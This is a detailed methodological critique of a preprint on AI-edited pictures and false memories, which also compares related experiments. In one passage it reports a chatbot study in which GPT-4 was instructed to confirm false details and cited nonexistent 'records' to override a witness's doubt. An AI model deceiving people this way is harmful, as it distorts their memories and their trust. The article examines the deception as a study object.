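The preprint lists three significant differences in confidence. People who watched the animated edits were more confident in their mistakes than people in each of the other three groups. The preprint lists no significant difference between people who saw edited stills and the control group.

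The published tests show increased confidence in false memories only for videos made from edited images, but most retellings make a broader claim. The MIT Media Lab writes that edited images, and particularly videos made from them, increased confidence in false memories. Yildirim wrote that people who saw altered images were "overly confident" in their false recollections. Maes made a similar remark to the Washington Post, according to IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Post's article.

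The difference is also modest. On the scale, 4 means "neutral" and 5 means "somewhat confident", so animated edits moved the average from between those two labels to a little above "somewhat confident". The preprint's discussion calls this "alarming confidence".

A higher average confidence in wrong answers does not mean that anyone became more confident, because the groups' wrong answers were of different kinds. Many of the control group's were probably near-guesses about details people had hardly noticed. Among people who watched animated edits, the wrong answers also included some from people who clearly remembered a military vehicle but placed it in the wrong set. Those answers raise the average even if each person is as confident as they would have been otherwise.

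In the preprint, Pataranutaporn and colleagues use the example of Steve Titus, whom a court wrongly convicted of rape in 1980. The victim had picked him out of a photo lineup with low confidence, but was much surer by the trial. They write that their study shows how false material could inflate a witness's confidence in the same way. However, their participants rated their confidence in each answer only once, after seeing the second set, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's confidence grew.

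### How the rank tests work

The researchers used the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare the groups' wrong answers and confidence. For wrong answers, the test ranks all 200 participants from 1 (fewest) to 200 (most), and tied participants share the average of their ranks. If the second set of pictures made no difference, every group's average rank should be near 100.5.

The actual average ranks, worked out from the published results, were about 70 for the control group, 86 for animated originals, 112 for edited stills and 132 for animated edits. The statistic H measures how far these averages lie from 100.5:

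H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × the sum of n × (average rank − (N + 1)/2)² over the four groups

Here N is 200 and n is the size of each group. A small adjustment for ties brings the result to the published 34.157.

Ranks suit these data because the scores don't follow a bell curve. One person with 11 wrong answers can pull a group's average up noticeably, but can't rank higher than 200th. A rank test shows whether one group tends to score higher than another, but it doesn't give the difference in a useful unit.

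Dunn's test divides the gap between two groups' average ranks by the gap that chance would typically produce. The control group and the group that saw animated edits differ by about 62 ranks, compared with about 11.5 expected from chance. Dividing the two gives 5.4, which corresponds to the preprint's P-value of 0.00000008.

### The missing correction

The preprint is inconsistent about how the researchers adjusted for testing six pairs of groups. According to the methods section, they used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every P-value by six, but according to the results section, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of getting any at all.

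The listed P-values don't seem to include either correction. H and the pairwise P-values come from the same average ranks, so a reader can check one against the other. If the P-values are uncorrected, they imply an H of 34.15 for wrong answers (the published value is 34.157), 30.44 for right answers (published as 30.448) and 8.59 for confidence in wrong answers (published as 8.581). If the P-values for wrong answers already included the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, H would have to be about 38.

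The stricter Bonferroni correction changes the memory results little. The p-values for all three listed differences in wrong answers stay below 0.002. The p-value for the difference in right answers between edited stills and animated edits rises from 0.0078 to 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

The confidence results are more fragile.

| Pair | Listed P | After Benjamini-Hochberg | After Bonferroni |
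|---|---|---|---|
| Control group and animated edits | 0.0139 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| Animated originals and animated edits | 0.0150 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Edited stills and animated edits | 0.0235 | 0.047 | 0.141 |

All three differences are barely significant with one correction and not significant with the other. The preprint also gives a stricter limit of 0.0071 (0.05 divided by seven) beside some of its results. The main analysis has seven measures (three counts, three confidence averages and the weighted score), so the researchers apparently meant to allow for testing all of them. The overall test of confidence in wrong answers gave P = 0.0354, which is above that limit.

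### People who made no mistakes

A participant who gave no wrong answers has no confidence ratings for wrong answers to average. The researchers don't explain in the preprint how they handled such participants. They could have excluded them, which would be the sensible choice, or their software could have entered a zero, which isn't on the scale.

Zeros would lower the control group's average most, because its members made the fewest mistakes. If everyone in that group had the same 18.9% chance of getting each question wrong, about four of the 49 would have made no mistakes. Their scores varied more than they would under that assumption, so six people with no mistakes is plausible. By the same calculation, almost everyone who watched animated edits would have made at least one mistake.

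If six people in the control group did count as zero, the average for the other 43 would be 5.17 instead of 4.54, and the rise in confidence for animated edits would shrink from 19% to about 5%.

The standard deviations fit this explanation. They are above 2 in the control group and among people who watched animated originals, but only 1.1 and 1.4 in the groups that saw edits. A group with six zeros and 43 ratings that varied as much as those for edited stills would have a standard deviation of about 2.0. The larger spread doesn't prove the explanation, because an average based on one or two wrong answers also varies more than an average based on four or five.

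The rank tests provide two more clues. Average confidence was half a point higher for edited stills than for the control group, but the P-values imply that the two groups' average ranks were almost identical. A few zeros would have this effect, because they lower an average much more than an average rank. The published H of 8.581 also fits a test that included all 200 people, for which the implied H is 8.59. Leaving out six people from the control group, five from animated originals and one from edited stills would raise the implied H to 8.78.

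So the researchers probably gave everyone a confidence value, including people who had made no mistakes. If that value was zero, part of the reported rise in confidence is the rise in wrong answers counted a second time, and the remaining rise may well not be statistically significant. Anyone with the raw data could settle this in a few minutes by repeating the test without those people.

### The weighted score

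Pataranutaporn and colleagues also combined answers and confidence in a single number for each participant:

Weighted score = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + s₁₂c₁₂

For each critical picture, s is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "unsure" and −1 for a wrong answer, and c is the confidence rating. The score can therefore range from −84 (always wrong and extremely confident) to 84 (always right and extremely confident).

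An invented participant gives six right answers, two "unsure" and four wrong. She rates her confidence in the right answers as 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 30, and in the wrong answers as 6, 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 18. Her "unsure" answers are not counted, whatever confidence she gives them, so her weighted score is 30 − 18 = 12.

| Group | Average weighted score | Score if every rating were 5 |
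|---|---|---|
| Control group | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Animated originals | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| Edited stills | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| Animated edits | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The right-hand column is a hypothetical score calculated only from the numbers of right and wrong answers. It falls almost as steeply as the real scores, so most of the drop comes from the answers rather than the confidence ratings. The weighted score therefore mostly repeats the main result and is not separate evidence about confidence. It does avoid the problem of people with no wrong answers, since they have nothing to subtract.

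The score also allows a rough estimate of how confident people were when they were right. Those who watched animated edits gave 4.64 wrong answers on average, with an average confidence rating of 5.4, which takes about 25 points off the score. Their average score was 3.0, so their 5.26 right answers must have added about 28 points, or 5.3 to 5.4 each. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that people with many mistakes were about as confident as people with few. Still, it suggests that confidence in this group was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

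For this score, the researchers used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares averages instead of ranks. They had planned to use ANOVA only for data that follow a bell curve, which they checked with the Shapiro-Wilk test. But they took a P-value below 0.05 on that test as evidence of a bell curve, when it is evidence against one. Under their plan, they should have used the Kruskal-Wallis test again.

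The mistake is unlikely to matter much. ANOVA still works well with groups of about 50 when the data depart moderately from a bell curve, and the result was far from borderline (F = 14.577, P = 0.00000001). Recalculating F from the published averages and standard deviations, with groups of 49, 50, 51 and 50 people, gives exactly the same value.

### Results by kind of edit

The third research question was whether changes to people, objects or the environment mislead people most. The table gives the false-memory rate for each kind of edit. The last row covers the critical pictures left out of the comparison.

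| Kind of edit | Control group | Animated originals | Edited stills | Animated edits | Control to animated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 2.4-fold |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% | 2.3-fold |
| Environment | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% | 3.5-fold |
| Remaining pictures | 31.3% | 36.0% | 37.9% | 39.3% | 1.3-fold |

The preprint understates the rise for environmental edits, giving it as 2.2-fold when dividing its own averages gives 3.5. The only figure of 2.2 in these results is for edits to people in still images.

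The kind of edit that looks most powerful depends on the measure. Environmental edits had the largest ratio relative to the control group, mainly because that group made so few mistakes on those pictures. Edits to people added the most percentage points, 26, compared with 24 for the environment and 21 for objects. Each increase has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the data don't show that any kind of edit is worse than another. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and didn't run a statistical test on it.

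The researchers also interpret their results inconsistently. In the introduction they conclude that "edits involving people have the most pronounced effect", but in the discussion they call details about people "less susceptible to additional distortion". The percentage-point differences support the conclusion in the introduction, but three pictures of each kind are too few to be confident in either.

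The three pictures with edited objects account for more than half of the overall gap between edited stills and animated edits. Edited stills raised mistakes about these objects by only 5 points over the control group, while animated edits raised them by 21. Motion may make an added vehicle or sign more memorable, but one unusually vivid or badly generated clip could have much the same effect.

#### The three remaining pictures

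The rates in the last row come from subtraction. The control group gave 111 wrong answers on the 12 critical pictures. Its rates for people, objects and the environment correspond to 28, 23 and 14 wrong answers, each out of 147 (49 people times three pictures). That leaves 46 wrong answers on the other three pictures, or 31%. For animated edits, the same steps give 59 wrong answers out of 150, or 39%.

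On these pictures, the control group made mistakes about twice as often as on the other nine, even though it had seen the true version twice. The photographs may have been harder to remember, or the questions harder to understand. Either way, the edits had little room to raise the error rate further. The small average increase could also hide one edit that fooled many people and another that helped them answer correctly.

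The headline ratio would have been 2.6 instead of 2.05 without these three pictures, and lower than 2.05 with three more like them. A statistical model that treated each answer separately, and allowed for differences between pictures as well as between people, would have shown how much the result depends on this selection of pictures.

### Results by type of picture

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also divided the 12 critical pictures into three content types, with four pictures in each. The groups differed significantly in wrong answers on all three types.

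| Type of picture | H | P |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 12.9 | 0.005 |
| News | 27.7 | 0.000004 |
| Documentary and archive | 23.6 | 0.00003 |

All three results would remain significant after a correction for testing three types of picture. They also show that the main finding doesn't come from one type alone, which is useful because the individual pictures seem to vary a lot.

The researchers also call the effect robust across types of image. But four pictures can't represent news photography or family albums, and the types differed in their edits as well as their subjects. The evidence is weakest for daily life, the type closest to the holiday and wedding photographs that phones edit automatically. This evidence may be weaker because people remember everyday scenes better, or because those four edits happened to be small.

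### Age and other personal factors

The researchers used a regression to estimate how the number of false memories changed with each personal factor while holding the others constant. Only age was significantly linked to the number of false memories. Each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer false memories (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.055), so a 60-year-old would have about 0.9 fewer than a 30-year-old.

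This is a little surprising, since memory for details usually declines with age. Older participants may have taken the task more seriously. The result could also be due to chance. The results table has eight lines, and the P-value for age, 0.010, would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that younger people are more susceptible to AI-induced false memories. Their published table can't be used to test this, because it has no terms for the interaction between age and experimental group. The invented averages below show why those terms matter.

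| Invented case | Younger, no edits | Older, no edits | Younger, edits | Older, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people make more mistakes in general | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Edits mislead younger people more | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Younger people could average four mistakes across all the groups, and older people three, for either of two reasons. Younger people might make more mistakes in general, with the edits adding two for everybody, or the edits might mislead younger people more, adding three mistakes for the young and one for the old. A model with a single figure for age would give the same answer in both cases. Distinguishing them takes an interaction term, which estimates whether the effect of the edits changes with age.

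With 200 people, the experiment could only weakly test whether the effect of age differed between people who saw edits and people who didn't. For the test to detect a difference, the two slopes would have to differ by nearly 0.05 mistakes per year of age, which is more than the estimated effect of age itself.

Gender, education, familiarity with AI filters, self-rated memory and scepticism had no significant link with the number of mistakes. But these estimates are also too imprecise to support the researchers' inference that anyone could fall victim, whatever their background. For example, people most familiar with AI filters could make anywhere from 0.8 fewer mistakes to 1.3 more, on average, than those least familiar with them.

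Some of the questions were also poor measures of their subject. One statement about memory was that the person could look at pictures of 16 common objects and remember the names of two. Nearly everyone can do this, so agreeing hardly distinguishes people with good memories from people with bad ones. The scepticism scale included statements such as "The rich manipulate press" and one about the World Health Organization hiding its true interests, but people who distrust institutions in this way can still trust the photographs they see.

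### Reporting errors

Several mistakes in the preprint are simple slips, while others affect how much weight a result can bear.

| In the preprint | Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| P = 8.246 for "unsure" answers | Misplaced decimal point | None |
| "P=0.0354, P>0.05" for confidence in wrong answers | 0.0354 is below 0.05 | Leaves it unclear whether the result counts as significant |
| Low Shapiro-Wilk P-values read as a sign of a bell curve | They are a sign of the opposite | Probably small |
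| Two different corrections named for pairwise tests | The P-values appear to include neither | Decides whether the confidence results are significant |
| 2.2-fold rise for environmental edits | The averages give 3.5-fold | Understates the rise |
| "Cognitive load" among the personal factors | The questionnaire had no such measure, but did ask about forgetting | Probably a wrong label |

None of these errors changes the finding that people who saw edits gave more wrong answers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues still report the 1.19 ratio for confidence in the abstract of their 2025 conference version, without mentioning that this result is much weaker than the one for false memories.

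### The preregistration

Both versions describe the experiment as preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data. A dated plan lets readers check whether the researchers chose their measures and tests in advance or after seeing which ones gave interesting results.

The study plan is number 188511 on the preregistration website AsPredicted. The preprint describes it as "not yet public for anonymity", presumably to keep reviewers from learning who wrote the paper. The paper came out under its authors' names in April 2025, but there still doesn't seem to be a public copy of the plan.

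The plan matters less for wrong answers, because that result is strong under any reasonable test. For confidence, it could settle whether the researchers had chosen the Bonferroni correction, whether they meant to apply the stricter limit to all seven measures, and how they intended to handle people who made no mistakes.

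## What experiments with other designs found

The experiment most easily confused with the picture study came from the same laboratory a month earlier. It also had 200 participants in four groups, and four of the picture study's five authors worked on it. But its participants watched a robbery instead of looking at photographs, and they got the false details from questions instead of edited images.

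### The chatbot that questioned witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a store, then had them play Pac-Man. The control group answered no questions before the memory test. Another group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The other two groups got the same questions from a chatbot. One group's chatbot gave no feedback, while the other's ran on GPT-4 and commented on every answer.

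The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to back up the false details. If people accepted one, the chatbot confirmed it and often elaborated on it. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported a tattoo.

All participants took a 25-question memory test, and 194 took it again about a week later. The table shows how often people reported the false detail on the five critical questions.

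| Group | Same day | A week later | Gap from control, same day | Gap from control, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Chatbot without feedback | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

These figures are shares of answers, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the 36.4% as a share of users. Flam's column, as printed in the Deccan Herald, reports that about a third of the misled participants recalled that the robbers came by car. This is probably a misreading of the 36.4%, which covers five different details.

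The second test fills a gap in the picture experiment, which measured only errors made within minutes. Chan and colleagues stress that people who used the GPT-4 chatbot had as many false memories after a week. However, the control group's false memories nearly doubled, so the gap between the groups shrank by about a third. Ordinary forgetting may explain the increase, but the first test could also have caused it, because questions such as whether a robber had a tattoo introduced the false details to people who hadn't met them before. Testing half the participants on the day and the rest a week later would have avoided this problem.

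The chatbot study also had a comparison group that the picture experiment lacked, made up of people who saw the event and were then given neither a true reminder nor a false detail. The comparison is imperfect because this group skipped the 10 to 20 minutes of questioning and so took the test with a fresher memory of the video.

The chatbot without feedback misled people about as much as the written survey did, and the small difference could easily be chance. The chatbot misled them significantly more when it gave feedback. The increase seems to have come from telling people that their wrong answers were right, which a human interviewer could also have done.

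The scoring was also stricter than in the picture experiment, where simply forgetting a soldier's uniform could add to the total of false memories. Here, people rated each detail from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"), and only ratings above 4 counted as false memories, so someone who had simply forgotten a robber's clothing couldn't add to the total.

#### A clue about the confidence results

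Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the GPT-4 chatbot as in the control group. They calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the rating, so any false memory scored at least 1. The control group averaged 0.475, so people with no false memories must have been counted as zero.

A rough calculation, assuming everyone in a group had the same chance of accepting each false detail, suggests that about 44% of the control group and 90% of the GPT-4 group would have had at least one false memory. Dividing the published averages by those shares gives an average confidence of about 1.1 among people with false memories in both groups. The reported doubling in confidence could therefore come entirely from more people having false memories.

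This makes it more likely that the picture study treated people who made no mistakes in the same way, as its standard deviations already suggested. Anyone can check how the chatbot study treated such people, because the team put its raw data on GitHub.

The robbery study's team replaced 39 people who failed the attention checks, but the picture preprint doesn't give this detail for its own sample. Age was the only personal factor linked to mistakes about the pictures, and it had no significant link with false memories of the robbery (P = 0.29). The estimate was in the same direction, with slightly fewer false memories among older people.

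### Honest and misleading versions of an article

The experiment in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the design that the picture study needed. In it, 180 people in five groups read an article. Afterwards, one group got an honest summary of the article, another got a misleading summary, a third discussed the article with an honest chatbot, a fourth discussed it with a misleading chatbot, and the fifth had neither a summary nor a chatbot.

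Participants who got neither formed a comparison group that the picture study lacked. The test was much like the picture study's. Participants answered yes, no or unsure and rated their confidence in each answer.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest correct ones, according to Hedrih. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the honest versions or no intervention, but that difference could have been due to chance.

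The summary result is a reason for caution because a summary is the closest match to an edited photograph. People only look at it and don't interact with it. But with 36 people per group, the margins of error were about 18% wider than with 50, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The misleading details were also in words, which may leave a weaker impression than a picture of a military vehicle in a street scene.

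### An accident video and a summary the next day

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found a much larger effect from summaries. Their September 2026 experiment, from Georgetown and the University of Washington, updates the 1978 stop-sign study.

The researchers used two 25-second animations of a red car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. They first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise each clip five times. Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 errors, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers had listed as central.

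In the memory experiment that followed, 360 American adults began the study, 331 finished both sessions, and 328 remained after attention checks, according to Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), a Russian account of the paper. In the first session, participants watched one of the animations. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and then answered 12 two-option questions. The critical question was which of the two signs had stood at the junction.

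Among people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. With about 164 people in each group, the 39-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

#### What the delay adds

The one-day delay makes this experiment more like ordinary life than the picture study, in which people saw the edits two minutes after the originals. People often read about an event, or see pictures of it, well after it happened.

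But the test came straight after the summary. In the chatbot study, by contrast, the misleading questions came minutes after the robbery, and a second test came a week later. Neither design shows what happens when someone encounters a false detail long after an event and has to recall the event long after that. Loftus and colleagues found in 1978 that misinformation has the largest effect when it comes just before a test, so the 2026 schedule probably produced a larger effect than many other schedules would have.

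Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, used a similar delay. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. Because the original event was also presented as text, the experiment is less directly relevant to memory for pictures.

#### How much was harm

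The comparison group in the accident experiment had read a true summary, so it had the same kind of advantage as the picture study's control group. A little algebra gives an idea of its size. Let f be the share of people who answered from whatever summary they had read, and let a be the accuracy of everyone else:

f + (1 − f)a = 0.836 for the accurate summary

(1 − f)a = 0.448 for the misleading summary

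Subtracting one from the other gives f = 0.388, and then a = 0.73. On these assumptions, people with no summary would have been right about 73% of the time. The misleading summary would have lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, and the accurate one would have raised it by 10. So about a quarter of the gap would come from the accurate summary helping, and the rest from the misleading one doing harm.

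The calculation assumes that people rely on true and false summaries equally. Some readers surely noticed the wrong sign and rejected it, which would change the split. Measuring the split directly would require a group that got no summary.

#### What the two-choice test can show

SmarterArticles infers that people "had swapped one piece" of the video for the version in the summary. The test can't show that, because it offered the original sign and the suggested one, like the standard test that McCloskey and Zaragoza criticised. It also had no "unsure" option, so people who didn't know the answer had to guess.

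The other 11 questions are a better measure of people's memories overall. Participants answered 91.4% of them correctly on average, and 96.6% knew that the scene took place in daytime, which no summary mentioned. Most people had evidently paid attention and remembered the clip well.

Still, the main result depends on a single detail, a road sign. Each person answered one question that counted toward that result, compared with 12 in the picture experiment. People may be unusually easy or unusually hard to mislead about a road sign, and testing more participants wouldn't settle that.

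#### Whether it mattered that AI wrote the summary

The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had, but all the summaries were based on one from ChatGPT. Among people who read a misleading summary, 46.3% of those told that AI wrote it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those told that a transcriber did.

With roughly 80 people in each group, the 3-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the AI label could have improved accuracy by as much as 18 points or reduced it by as much as 12. That range is too wide to support the conclusion in Neuroscience News that knowing about the AI "offered zero cognitive defense". Medical Insider is more cautious, noting that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people's attitudes to AI never matter.

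This comparison partly fills the gap left by the picture experiment, where everybody saw the "AI-enhanced" label. But it compares two kinds of author. A plain warning that the text contained mistakes could help considerably, even if a label that named AI protected people no better than one that named a transcriber.

The researchers also inserted the wrong sign themselves, much as the MIT team chose its own edits. The most common mistake in the 20 real summaries was leaving things out, and a missing detail doesn't suggest a wrong answer the way a false one does. The study therefore shows that AI summaries contain many errors and that one carefully placed error can mislead people, but not how often the errors AI makes unprompted would mislead them.

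### Deepfakes compared with plain text

Unlike the experiments above, *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) used video to mislead people. It came before the MIT study and used deepfake clips from films that don't exist. One showed Will Smith as Neo in a remake of *The Matrix*, and another showed Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie in *The Shining*.

Each participant learned about six remakes, four real and two invented. Three came as a short text and three as a text with a clip. The team removed 111 people, a fifth of everyone who completed the survey, because they admitted that they hadn't watched the videos. The final sample had 436 people.

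| Invented remake | Remembered after text and deepfake | Remembered after text only |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |

The average was about 49% in both formats, and none of the four differences was significant. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes are not especially effective at distorting memories of films.

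The study counted people as having a false memory even if they said they had only heard of a remake, or had seen clips of it, which those in the video condition had just done. It also had no group that answered without first reading about the remakes. The 49% therefore doesn't measure how many false memories the study created, and the comparison between formats is the more reliable finding.

The MIT team showed participants stills or videos but didn't test written descriptions, such as a sentence saying that the street had a military vehicle in it. These might have worked just as well. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 50% of people formed a false memory of a balloon ride after seeing a fake photograph of it, and 80% did after reading a written account. One explanation is that readers have to imagine the scene for themselves and later mistake what they imagined for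 a memory.

This result could still be consistent with the picture experiment, where animation seemed to increase mistakes by about 6 percentage points. The film study could have missed an effect of that size because, with two invented films per person, its average difference between formats has a margin of error of about 7 points. The tasks also differ. Believing that a film exists doesn't require remembering how anything looked, and moving images may matter more when the question is about a visual detail.

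Participants rated the deepfakes' realism from 50 out of 100 for *The Matrix* to 72 for *Indiana Jones*, but they remembered the two films about equally often. Four films are too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with Nash's finding that crude fakes of the royal wedding misled people nearly as well as good ones.

People also became more sceptical after the researchers told them that some of the remakes might be invented. When participants rated how likely each film was to be real, from 0 to 100, the fake films averaged 30 and the real ones 66. Clips made the real films more believable, but not the fake ones.

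### The claim to be the first study of manipulated video

Several studies of manipulated video and false memory came before the one by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first. The film study, one of the later ones, appeared more than a year before theirs.

In 2009, Nash, Wade and Brewer studied why doctored images distort memory. They filmed people copying simple actions and, two days later, showed them clips of other actions, some doctored to suggest that they had performed those too. Nash and Wade published another paper that year, with Stephen Lindsay, on doctored videos and imagination. In a 2010 experiment that Murphy and colleagues describe, Wade's team showed people a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task. Those who saw the video were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed the cheating as those who only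 heard that a video existed, though people can sign such a statement without remembering the event.

In 2021, Gillian Murphy and Emma Flynn presented invented news stories as deepfakes (AI-made videos), as text, or as text with a photograph. Many people who saw a deepfake reported remembering the invented events, but deepfakes didn't reliably produce more false memories than the other two formats.

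Chan and others on the MIT team knew about this kind of work. A month before the picture preprint, they wrote in the chatbot paper that earlier studies had "largely examined how deepfakes and misleading information affect memory". The picture study's contribution was to vary editing and motion separately, which the older video studies had not done.

### Replications and critiques

As of early December 2026, there doesn't seem to be a direct replication of the picture experiment or a published critique devoted to it. Press coverage in October 2026 reported only the original data.

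These experiments support the general idea that a false detail from an AI system can make people less accurate about something they saw, and the accident study does so with more people and a longer delay. They can't replace a replication, because they don't test whether those 12 edits would mislead a new sample, whether animation adds anything, or whether wrong answers would double again. The evidence is stronger for the stop-sign experiment that inspired this line of research, since an independent team successfully repeated it in 2025.

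The table sets the main designs side by side.

| Experiment | Seen first | What misled | Delay | Comparison group | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, pictures, 2024 | 24 photographs | AI-edited stills or videos | 2 minutes before the second set, then an immediate test | Saw the originals again | Agree, disagree or unsure; 12 critical questions | 39% wrong with animated edits, 19% in the control group |
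| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Robbery video | Questions in a survey or from a chatbot | Minutes, with a second test after a week | No questions | Scale from no to yes; 5 critical questions | 36% false with the GPT-4 chatbot, 11% in the control group; 37% and 20% after a week |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, articles, 2025 | Article | Summary or chatbot | Summary or chat followed the article | Honest version, or nothing | Yes, no or unsure | Most false memories with the misleading chatbot; no clear effect of the summary |
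| Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026 | Accident animation | Wrong road sign in a summary | 24 to 48 hours before the summary, then an immediate test | Accurate summary | Choice of two signs | 45% right after a misleading summary, 84% after an accurate one |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2023 | No original event | Text with a deepfake clip | None | Text only | Whether people knew the film | About 49% false in both formats |
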